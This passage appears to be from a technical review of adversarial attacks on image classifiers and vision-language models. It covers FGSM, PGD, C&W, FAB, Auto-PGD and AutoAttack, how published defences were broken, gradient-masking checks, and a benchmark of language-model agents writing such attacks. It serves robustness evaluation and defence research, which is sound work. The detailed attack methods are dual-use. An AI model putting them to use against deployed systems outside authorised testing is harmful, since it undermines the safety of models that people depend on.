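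Goodfellow and colleagues take these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that this explanation's basic assumption is false. Many networks are piecewise linear: they divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation held strictly, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. The paper reports that they do not, and that a line in the FGSM direction crosses more regions than a line in a random direction.

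This rules out exact linearity. But a count of regions doesn't measure how much the slope changes from one to the next, and FGSM needs only the signs of the gradient to stay mostly right. That assumption becomes less safe as the attack moves further from the original image.

FGSM's single step always uses the whole budget, so it can jump past a nearby adversarial example. The effect is visible on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on all 50,000 validation images. Budgets as small as 2/255 halved the classifier's accuracy, but increasing the budget up to 32/255 made almost no further difference. Accuracy approached zero only at around 128/255, when the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people too.

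### Iterated FGSM: many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues' remedy was to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x, and xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the clip function keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid range. They set α to one level on the 0 to 255 scale and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε measured in levels. A budget of 8 levels therefore gets 10 steps, two more than the minimum needed to reach the limit.

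Suppose the gradient for one input value is positive for the first three steps and negative for the next seven. The value goes up by 3 levels and then down by 7, so it ends 4 levels below where it began. FGSM would have raised it by 8 levels.

Kurakin and colleagues found the iterated attack stronger than FGSM at budgets below 48/255. The difference is much larger for targeted attacks. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest budget at which each method made the classifier output a randomly chosen label. FGSM succeeded on 2% of the photographs and the iterated version on 99%. When any wrong label counted as success, both methods succeeded every time, with the same average budget. An evaluation that reports only untargeted results on an undefended model may therefore fail to distinguish a weak attack from a strong one.

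### PGD: random starts

The attack now known as PGD comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its update is the same as in iterated FGSM, with the clip written as a projection, Π, onto the set of allowed images:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

PGD differs in that it starts from a random image within the budget, and it can repeat the search from several such starts. The original image counts as robust only if every search fails. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack usually divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

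Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on images attacked with PGD, then attacked the trained networks with increasing effort. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and for handwritten digits at 0.3.

| Network | Attack | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
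| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |
| Digits | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| Digits | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| Digits | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| Digits | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| Digits | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| Digits | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points. Measured accuracy on digits was still falling at 2,000 steps per image.

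To see whether PGD was missing much stronger attacks, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with significantly higher loss, so a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

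The conjecture has not held up well, even on their own digit network. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, attacked that network at a budget of 0.33, slightly above the one it was trained for. Their gradient-based attack reduced accuracy to 49.1%, compared with 60.1% for PGD with tuned settings. Agreement between restarts is weak evidence that an attack has worked, since every search may stop short for the same reason, such as a vanishing gradient.

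### The C&W solver

The C&W attack minimises distance plus c times a loss based on logits, with a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid. Carlini and Wagner solve this with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each variable using running averages of past gradients. They also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which gave equally good results but converged much more slowly.

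The attack proceeds in two nested loops:

1. Choose a value of c and run Adam, for up to 10,000 steps in their comparison of objectives.
2. If the result has the target label, record its distance and try a smaller c. If not, try a larger one.
3. Repeat for 20 rounds and return the closest adversarial image.

That makes 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target. Adam came within 5% of the best value in 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so a tenth of the steps would usually be enough. Carlini and Wagner also suggest starting from several random points to avoid poor local solutions, with each point no further from the original than the closest adversarial image found so far.

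The attack continues until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by a margin κ. With κ = 0, it stops at the decision boundary. A larger κ produces a more confident misclassification, which is useful for transfer attacks, but moves the image further from the original.

The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions need extra steps because gradient descent handles those distances badly. The ℓ0 distance has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner run the ℓ2 attack, find the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, restore it to its original value and freeze it, then run the attack again on the remaining pixels. They repeat this until the attack fails.

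The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The gradient penalises only the first, so the next step may swap them, and the search goes back and forth. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth each time all the changes fall below it.

### Attacks that follow the boundary

Other smallest-change attacks use the geometry of the three-pixel example directly. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates where the nearest boundary would be, moves there, and repeats until the label changes. It is fast, but no step keeps the image close to the original.

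FAB adds this missing constraint. At each step, Croce and Hein approximate the boundary by a flat surface and find the points on it closest to the current image and to the original. The next image is a weighted average of these two points, pushed slightly past the surface to help it cross the boundary. If the label has changed, FAB moves the image 10% of the way back towards the original and continues. A final search along the line between the original and the adversarial image looks for a closer image that still changes the label.

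FAB also accounts for the valid pixel range when it calculates these points, whereas DeepFool ignores the range and clips afterwards. Suppose the first pixel in the linear example had been 0.05, with the margin still 0.25. The ideal ℓ∞ change of 0.071 would take that pixel below zero. Clipping it to zero leaves a margin of about 0.04, so the attack does not reach the boundary. The exact solution lowers the first pixel by the available 0.05 and changes the other two by 0.1 each, which reaches the boundary.

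Brendel and colleagues start their attack on the other side of the decision boundary, at a real image that the model already labels differently. The attack uses up to ten bisections to find the boundary between that image and the original, then moves along it. Each step gets as close to the original as it can while staying on the estimated boundary, within the valid pixel range, and within a maximum step length. Because the search stays near the boundary, it avoids the areas around the original image where a defence may have flattened the gradient.

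They compared it with the C&W attack, for which they tried 96 combinations of settings. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the median ℓ2 distance was 0.72 for the new attack and 0.75 for C&W. On the digit network, the medians were 1.15 and 3.24, so a researcher who relied on C&W there would have overestimated the distortion needed to fool the network by almost a factor of three. However, PGD with Adam did slightly better than the new attack in one targeted ℓ∞ test.

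### Auto-PGD: choosing the step size automatically

A practical weakness of PGD is that the user has to choose the step size. A large step can keep overshooting the best point, while a small one may not get far enough. Adding iterations doesn't necessarily help. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes, the loss levelled off early in most cases. An attack reported as "PGD with 1,000 steps" may therefore have made little progress after the first few dozen.

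Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and reduces them when progress slows. The user sets only the number of iterations.

Each update first takes an ordinary projected step to a temporary point z, then adds momentum from the previous move:

z = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

Here η is the current step size. Suppose a pixel value has gone from 100 to 104. If the gradient step would take it to 108, the new value is 104 + 3 + 1 = 108. If the gradient step would take it back to 100, the new value is 104 − 3 + 1 = 102, so momentum halves the reversal.

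The first step size is 2ε, large enough to cross the entire allowed range of a pixel value. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve it. For a run of 100 iterations these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early phase gets more time to explore. Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these is true:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss;
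- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

At the first checkpoint, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have succeeded to satisfy the 75% rule. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point it has found. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16 levels, and eight halvings would reduce it to a sixteenth of a level.

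The checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations, so the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a complete run of 100. The longer run raises the loss more slowly at first but usually reaches a higher loss by the end, so stopping it early loses much of the benefit.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers. The six versions used three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. This comparison is demanding because the best version of PGD could differ from one classifier to another.

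Auto-PGD's average gains were small. Against the single version of PGD that most often did best, it lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00% with cross-entropy and from 50.47% to 48.53% with DLR. Its main advantage is that it avoids a bad step size without tuning. Where it lost, the winner was usually PGD with steps of 2ε, which jumps around so much that Croce and Hein liken it to an informed random search. They suspect that those classifiers have misleading gradients, which a better step size cannot fix.

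### AutoAttack: four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks that work differently. It counts an image as broken if any of the four finds an adversarial version within the perturbation budget.

| Part | What it looks for | Runs | Budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label | 1 | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Each of nine target labels | 9 | 100 iterations |
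| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that reaches each of nine target labels | 9 | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label, without gradients | 1 | 5,000 queries |

(The introduction to the paper mentions five restarts for each gradient-based attack, which does not match the settings it gives later.)

Square Attack tries random changes to square areas of the image and keeps those that help, using only the model's output scores to judge them. It can therefore make progress where the gradient is zero or misleading.

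The nine targets are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. They cover every wrong label in a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 in ImageNet. Targeting also keeps FAB's computation manageable, because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which is practical for ten classes but not for 1,000.

Croce and Hein justify the targeted versions empirically. On photographs, targeted Auto-PGD gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.48 percentage points. Some of this gap may come from extra computation, because they ran the targeted attack with nine targets but the untargeted attack with only five restarts. On handwritten digits, the untargeted version was usually better, but Square Attack beat both.

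Croce and Hein intended AutoAttack's standard settings for deterministic classifiers, and they give different settings for classifiers with a random component. Both Auto-PGD attacks become untargeted and average 20 gradients computed at the same image before each step. Square Attack averages the loss over 20 forward passes and stops after 1,000 iterations. The ensemble omits FAB because attacks that search for the smallest change do badly against randomness.

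### What each attack costs

The table gives the maximum computation for one image under the settings above. Queries are forward passes by an attack that uses no gradients.

| Attack | Gradient steps | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0 |
| Iterated FGSM, budget 8/255 | 10 | 0 |
| PGD, 20 steps, one start | 20 | 0 |
| Auto-PGD, 100 iterations, one run | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 0 |
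| C&W, 20 rounds of 10,000 steps | 200,000 | 0 |
| AutoAttack, standard version | 1,900 | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack, version for randomised models | 4,000 | 20,000 |

FAB needs a second forward pass in each iteration, to check whether the label has changed, and three more at the end of each run. This brings the total for standard AutoAttack to 1,900 backward and 7,827 forward passes per image. If the software drops an image as soon as one attack succeeds on it, only the images that survive go through all of these passes, so robust models take longest to test.

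AutoAttack uses about as many gradient steps as PGD with 20 starts of 100 steps, but spreads them over two losses and two kinds of search. C&W uses roughly a hundred times as many at these settings, or about ten times as many if each round stops at 1,000 steps. One C&W run covers every ℓ2 budget, while AutoAttack needs a separate run for each, but five AutoAttack runs would still take only 9,500 gradient steps.

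### Learned updates and newer losses

Researchers have since tried to improve both the update rule and the loss. In 2021, Yang and colleagues replaced PGD's sign rule with a small recurrent network that uses the current gradient and its memory of earlier steps to choose the direction of the next step. They trained it to raise the loss over the whole attack, with a penalty for deviating too far from PGD's direction.

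A learned rule may work only on the defences used to train it. To reduce this risk, Yang and colleagues split the training defences into two groups in each round. They updated the rule on one group and favoured updates that also improved attacks on the other. They report lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 12 defences they tested. That result also relied on a separate technique for choosing varied starting points, so it does not show how much the learned rule contributed. All 12 defences were networks trained on adversarial images, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of defence.

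In 2025, Yu and colleagues proposed a loss to limit rounding errors without changing the update rule. Since PGD and Auto-PGD accept any differentiable loss, an evaluator can try it by replacing the loss function and keeping the rest of the attack, including its step sizes and restarts.

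## Why these attacks are the standard baseline and how to tell when one has failed

Gradient attacks directly target the quantity that an evaluation measures, whereas rotating a photograph or adding fog changes the image without targeting that quantity. One backward pass shows how the loss changes with each pixel value, while a query without gradients returns at most one score per class. Other researchers can copy the budget exactly, and they can copy the rest of the attack too if its settings are fixed, as in AutoAttack.

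These attacks have also long exposed false claims. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence a research contribution, so attack papers tend to target eight or more.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink a network by training a small network on a large one's probabilities (80% a "7", 20% a "1") instead of on single-class labels. Papernot and colleagues turned it into a defence by making both networks the same size and dividing the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. They trained the first network at a high temperature, used its probabilities as labels to train the second at the same temperature, then ran the second at T = 1.

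The defence looked very strong because it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It also seemed to improve steadily as the temperature T rose. On handwritten digits, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner traced much of this to the size of the logits. A network whose logits are divided by 100 during training learns to make them about 100 times larger, and at T = 1 they enter the softmax undivided. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. With logits that large, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero, so attacks that used the softmax output had no usable gradient. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack worked again once it used a loss based on logits.

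Other attacks failed for different reasons. One that chooses pixels by their effect on the logits had usable gradients, but it gave every logit equal weight. It would reject a change that raised the target class's logit by 10 if it also raised the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class had no chance of being predicted. FGSM failed at first because of the zero gradient, but it still failed after the logits were rescaled, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

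Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image, under all three distance metrics, against networks distilled at temperature 100. They also trained distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the average distance from an original image to its adversarial version.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* concludes that defensive distillation adds almost no value, which is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10. With random targets, distillation raised the attack's mean ℓ2 distance from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST. But the distilled CIFAR-10 network was still easy to fool, because a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over an image changes each colour value by less than 3 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

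Carlini and Wagner then broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial images on an ordinary network and tested them on the distilled one. They used a setting, κ, which can be raised to produce images that the first network misclassifies more confidently. Between two ordinary digit networks, nearly all such images transferred once κ reached about 20. Transfer to the distilled network required a higher κ, but the rate reached 100% at κ = 40. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any new defence this way, alongside a strong direct attack, because the transfer test works even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

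### AutoAttack on published defences

Many defences besides distillation have proved less robust than first reported. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers, using the same settings throughout. For 48 of the 49 deterministic classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy was also below the published figure in all nine tests of randomised classifiers, by more than 10 points in seven.

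The one exception was a classifier with a published robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. The published figure came from a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, which is about 19 times AutoAttack's maximum.

Some of the corrections reversed the ranking of defences. A classifier by Wang and Zhang had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, almost 20 points above Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 26.93%, 17 points below the same network.

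For one digit classifier, formal verification guarantees that at least 93.32% of test images stay correctly classified within the perturbation budget. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so it missed adversarial versions of at most 0.64% of the images. The published accuracy under attack was 96.38%.

The sample is incomplete because several authors did not reply or could not supply a model, and some published figures came from only part of the test set. Sampling could therefore explain part of the small differences, but not drops of 30 points.

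Croce and Hein do not call AutoAttack the ultimate attack. They propose it as the minimal test for any new defence.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients, occurs when a model's gradient fails to lead an attack to adversarial images that exist nearby. Designers often cause it unintentionally. Distillation masked gradients through rounding. A defence can also mask them with a step that has no useful derivative, or with randomness that changes the gradient's direction on every run.

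Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a change large enough to reach the next level still alters the network's input. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the output and treat it as leaving its input unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually accurate enough to guide the attack.

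*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* made the problem widely known in 2018. The following year, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* set out guidelines for evaluations, which include looking for signs that the attack has failed. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow these guidelines could overestimate robustness, which they attribute to the need to tune attacks for each defence.

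### Loss curves, steps and restarts

The quickest check is to plot the loss at each step for the images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If the cross-entropy loss is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the model must still be classifying the image correctly. On a task with ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means that the correct class has a probability below one tenth, so another class must be more probable.

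A loss curve that stays at zero suggests that the gradient has vanished. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If it swings up and down, the step size may be too large or the model may be randomised. Plotting each image separately is safer than plotting the average, because one image with a loss of 50 and nine with a loss of zero average 5, which looks normal.

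Ordinary PGD often levels off too early, so a flat curve does not prove that the attack has found the worst case. The next check is to double the number of steps, then add random restarts. If robust accuracy keeps falling, the earlier figure was too high, but if it stops falling, the attack may have either converged or got stuck.

### A very large budget

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then has no information about the original image, so its accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so true robust accuracy is zero for any deterministic classifier that doesn't give every image the same label.

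An attack that leaves 30% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 has therefore failed, and its result at 8/255 is not credible either. Testing several budgets in between is also worthwhile. True robust accuracy can never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does. If measured accuracy rises, the attack is missing adversarial images at the larger budget.

This check mostly catches severe failures. An attack can reduce accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.5 and still miss most of the adversarial images at 8/255, where there are far fewer.

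### When an attack without gradients does better

Square Attack uses only the model's scores, so a gradient attack that works properly should usually beat it. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested. One is the network from Mądry et al., and the others come from defence papers by Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al.

| Classifier | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
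|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point and Square Attack does much worse, as one would hope. On Pang's network, Square Attack beats Auto-PGD with cross-entropy by 54 points, but two other gradient attacks succeed on every image. The gradient was therefore usable, and the problem was with the cross-entropy attack.

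Xiao's classifier is the clearest case of gradient masking. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the image can abruptly alter which signals it keeps. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack lowered accuracy almost 12 points further than the best gradient attack.

A small lead for Square Attack over the gradient attacks is less alarming than a large one. Square Attack did better than every gradient attack on eight of nine digit classifiers. One of those eight was the classifier with the formal proof of robustness, where the lead was less than one percentage point. The gradient attacks missed a few adversarial examples there, but the classifier was robust.

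Researchers still use this check. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a paper on adversarial training that takes less compute, reports that FAB and Square Attack found nothing that the two versions of Auto-PGD had missed, and describes this as consistent with no masking. That cautious wording is appropriate because Square Attack is much weaker than Auto-PGD on most CIFAR-10 classifiers, so it could easily find nothing new even if Auto-PGD had missed some images.

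### Classifiers that behave randomly

If a classifier adds random noise to its input, an attack that uses a single gradient per step may be fitting the noise. For such models, AutoAttack averages 20 gradients before each step, which reduces independent noise in the gradient by a factor of about 4.5.

This made a large difference for one randomised defence in Croce and Hein's test. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy from the published 52.8% to 26.3%. For another family of three models, in which the randomness had little influence, they attacked only one model with the ordinary deterministic settings and reused the resulting images on the other two. Robust accuracy on one of those two fell from a published 47.6% to 9.92%.

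An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose the model mislabels an altered image on 30% of runs. If at least one error in ten runs counts as a success, the attack succeeds about 97% of the time. If the model has to be wrong on most runs, the same image will usually count as a failure. Croce and Hein averaged over five runs, which gives the accuracy a user would see on a typical run.

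### Planting an adversarial example

All the checks so far look for symptoms of a failed attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a direct test: build a version of the model that certainly has an adversarial example, and see whether the attack finds it. They compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A critic can reject a proof by finding a faulty step, without showing that the theorem is false.

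For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, which turns internal features into logits.
2. Draw random images well inside the budget, and at least one exactly at its edge. With a budget of 8 levels, the inner images might differ from the original by at most 4.
3. Train a new final layer with two labels, one for the original and the inner images and the other for the edge images. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
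4. Scale the new layer so that its logits are about as large as the original ones, since their size alone can hide the gradient.
5. Run the original attack, unchanged, on the new classifier.

Each edge image is now an adversarial example by construction, because it is within the budget and has a different label. The test score is the share of cases in which the attack finds an image with the second label.

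The test must also be hard enough to distinguish strong attacks from weak ones. Zimmermann and colleagues check this by running a purely random search with about as many tries as the attack has steps. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy. Moving the boundary closer to the edge images makes it harder. They tried harder versions of the test on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, using three attacks that had left 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% robust accuracy on the real model. The first two attacks scored lower as the test became harder, while the third and strongest kept a perfect score.

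The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test, which has a pass mark of 95%. One of these evaluations was of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had yet broken. The original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a bug left some layers updating their statistics, which changed the network during the search. After those layers were frozen and PGD was raised from 20 steps to 75, the attack found the planted example every time. On the real defence, the corrected attack reduced robust accuracy from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

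All 13 original evaluations turned out to be flawed, so the result measures how often the test catches a flawed evaluation. The test missed two of them. In the first, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted label even when that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test missed this bug because the planted classifier labels every original image correctly. In the second, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

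Nine of the 13 improved attacks passed. The other four broke the defences they targeted but failed the test, which suggests that stronger attacks exist. The adversarial images they found are still valid. A model that does not end in an ordinary linear layer, such as one that compares an image with its nearest neighbours, needs its own version of the test.

### Adaptive attacks

Once a check has shown that an attack is weak, the next step is to build a stronger one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how its authors did this for 13 defences. They read each paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable, then designed a loss that gradient descent could use to exploit the weakness. They chose a way to minimise that loss, looked at what went wrong, and tried again. They published results for every defence they initially selected, not just those that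 were easy to break. They also caution that a broken defence may still contain a useful idea.

If a defence includes a detector that rejects images that look adversarial, the attack's loss has to change, because a successful image must fool both the classifier and the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the original attack on one such defence had ignored the detector. They replaced it with a PGD attack whose loss has two terms. One favours a wrong label, and the other pulls the image's internal features towards those of a real image. Robust accuracy fell from the published 99% to below 12%.

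They also adapted the planted test to such defences. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted images. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may reject very few images in the new problem. They therefore added an inverted version, in which the detector rejects the planted images and the attack has to find one of them. An attack should pass both versions, but the original attack scored only 26% and 63%.

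### AI agents that write attacks

Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could write them. Their benchmark has 75 defences for image classifiers: 51 use real research code, and 24 are published defences rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. The language model agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and it succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to below half its original value.

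General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The benchmark paper then introduces an agent that works in four stages: run the defence correctly, make it differentiable, try one FGSM step, and extend that to PGD. With this agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only six of the 51 real defences (a figure in the paper gives nine). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises and 11 of the real defences.

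Most failures happened before the attack itself began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the real defences to run correctly and made 22 of those differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. In another case, the agent invented a gradient for a step that had no derivative, but it was useless for finding adversarial images. When PGD failed because of gradient masking, the model never correctly identified a fix.

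These experiments date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so the success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The cost was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. The gap in success rates between exercises and real code is probably the more lasting result, since anyone who tested agents only on the exercises would have greatly overestimated them.

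### RobustBench and the case against a fixed test

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard ranking defended classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, supplemented by adaptive evaluations from other researchers. It remains the reference point in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as its standard tool, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its new defence with a typical set of attacks: FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a 30-step ℓ∞ attack labelled C&W, and AutoAttack.

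Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The last column below gives the average accuracy lost on unaltered images, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. (CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean robust accuracy | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
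| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |

The leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation budget of 8/255 has 93.6% accuracy without an attack and 75.28% robust accuracy, up from 65.87% for the top entry in late 2020. It still misclassifies about a quarter of these small photographs under attack, with changes that most people would barely notice. The newest entries in this track are from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best recent models.

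One objection to a fixed test is that people will fit their defences to it. A team that tries twenty designs and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score may have unintentionally picked a design on which those four attacks happen to do badly.

There is some evidence that defences could overfit to AutoAttack. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built ensembles by repeatedly adding the attack and number of steps that broke the most additional images per step. They built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each using a single CIFAR-10 model, then ran them unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences. On 29 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than any previous evaluation had. AutoAttack had therefore missed adversarial images on most of these defences, although this does not show that the designers had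 overfitted to it. The new ensembles are also fixed, and Liu, Peng and Tang too recommend them only as a minimal test.

RobustBench replies that adaptive evaluations are valuable but slow and impossible to standardise. It instead excludes some kinds of model, such as classifiers whose gradient is zero, and argues that a fixed attack can measure the rest accurately. It also accepts stronger attacks and outside adaptive evaluations, so the score of an entry overfitted to the fixed attack can be lowered later.

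The late-2020 leaderboard gives this reply some support. For five entries, the original papers reported lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack found, but the largest difference was 0.06 points. But the argument depends on the leaderboard's entry rules. If a model has a detector, a random component or a step that blocks gradients, high robust accuracy under AutoAttack is much weaker evidence, and an adaptive attack is needed.

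## Running the attack on vision-language models

AutoAttack assumes a classifier with a fixed list of labels. CLIP fits this assumption once the evaluator supplies the list, but a model such as LLaVA, which writes text, does not. To attack such a model, the evaluator has to choose which words the attack should make less likely, which question to ask and how to score the reply. Each choice can change the result by tens of percentage points.

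### CLIP as a classifier

CLIP's text embeddings act as fixed class weights and its scaled similarities act as logits, so cross-entropy and the margin loss work as they do on any classifier. DLR does too, provided there are at least three labels.

Numerical precision matters more than usual because CLIP multiplies its similarities by a constant, typically 100. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.31 to the correct sentence and 0.22 to the only other one. The logits then differ by 9, so the correct class has a probability of 0.9999, which a 16-bit format rounds to 1. Cross-entropy loses part of its gradient as a result, as it does with other large logits, even in an undefended model.

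Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use a simpler loss on CLIP-like classifiers. They lower the similarity between the image and its correct sentence, using 10 PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. This avoids the softmax but ignores the other labels. Suppose the similarities are 0.28 for "dog", the correct label, and 0.22 for "cat". Lowering both by 0.10 improves this loss more than lowering "dog" by 0.03 and raising "cat" by 0.04, but only the second change alters the predicted label. The margin loss ranks the second change higher, so it is usually a better choice for measuring robust accuracy.

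### Losses on the words of an answer

For a model that writes text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of a reference answer. If the answer has tokens y₁ to y_T, this is

L = −[log P(y₁) + log P(y₂) + … + log P(y_T)],

where each probability depends on the altered image, the question and the earlier tokens of the reference answer. An untargeted attack raises L for a correct answer. A targeted attack lowers L for a text that the attacker has chosen. Supplying the reference tokens instead of the model's own, which is known as teacher forcing, means that one forward pass can score the whole answer.

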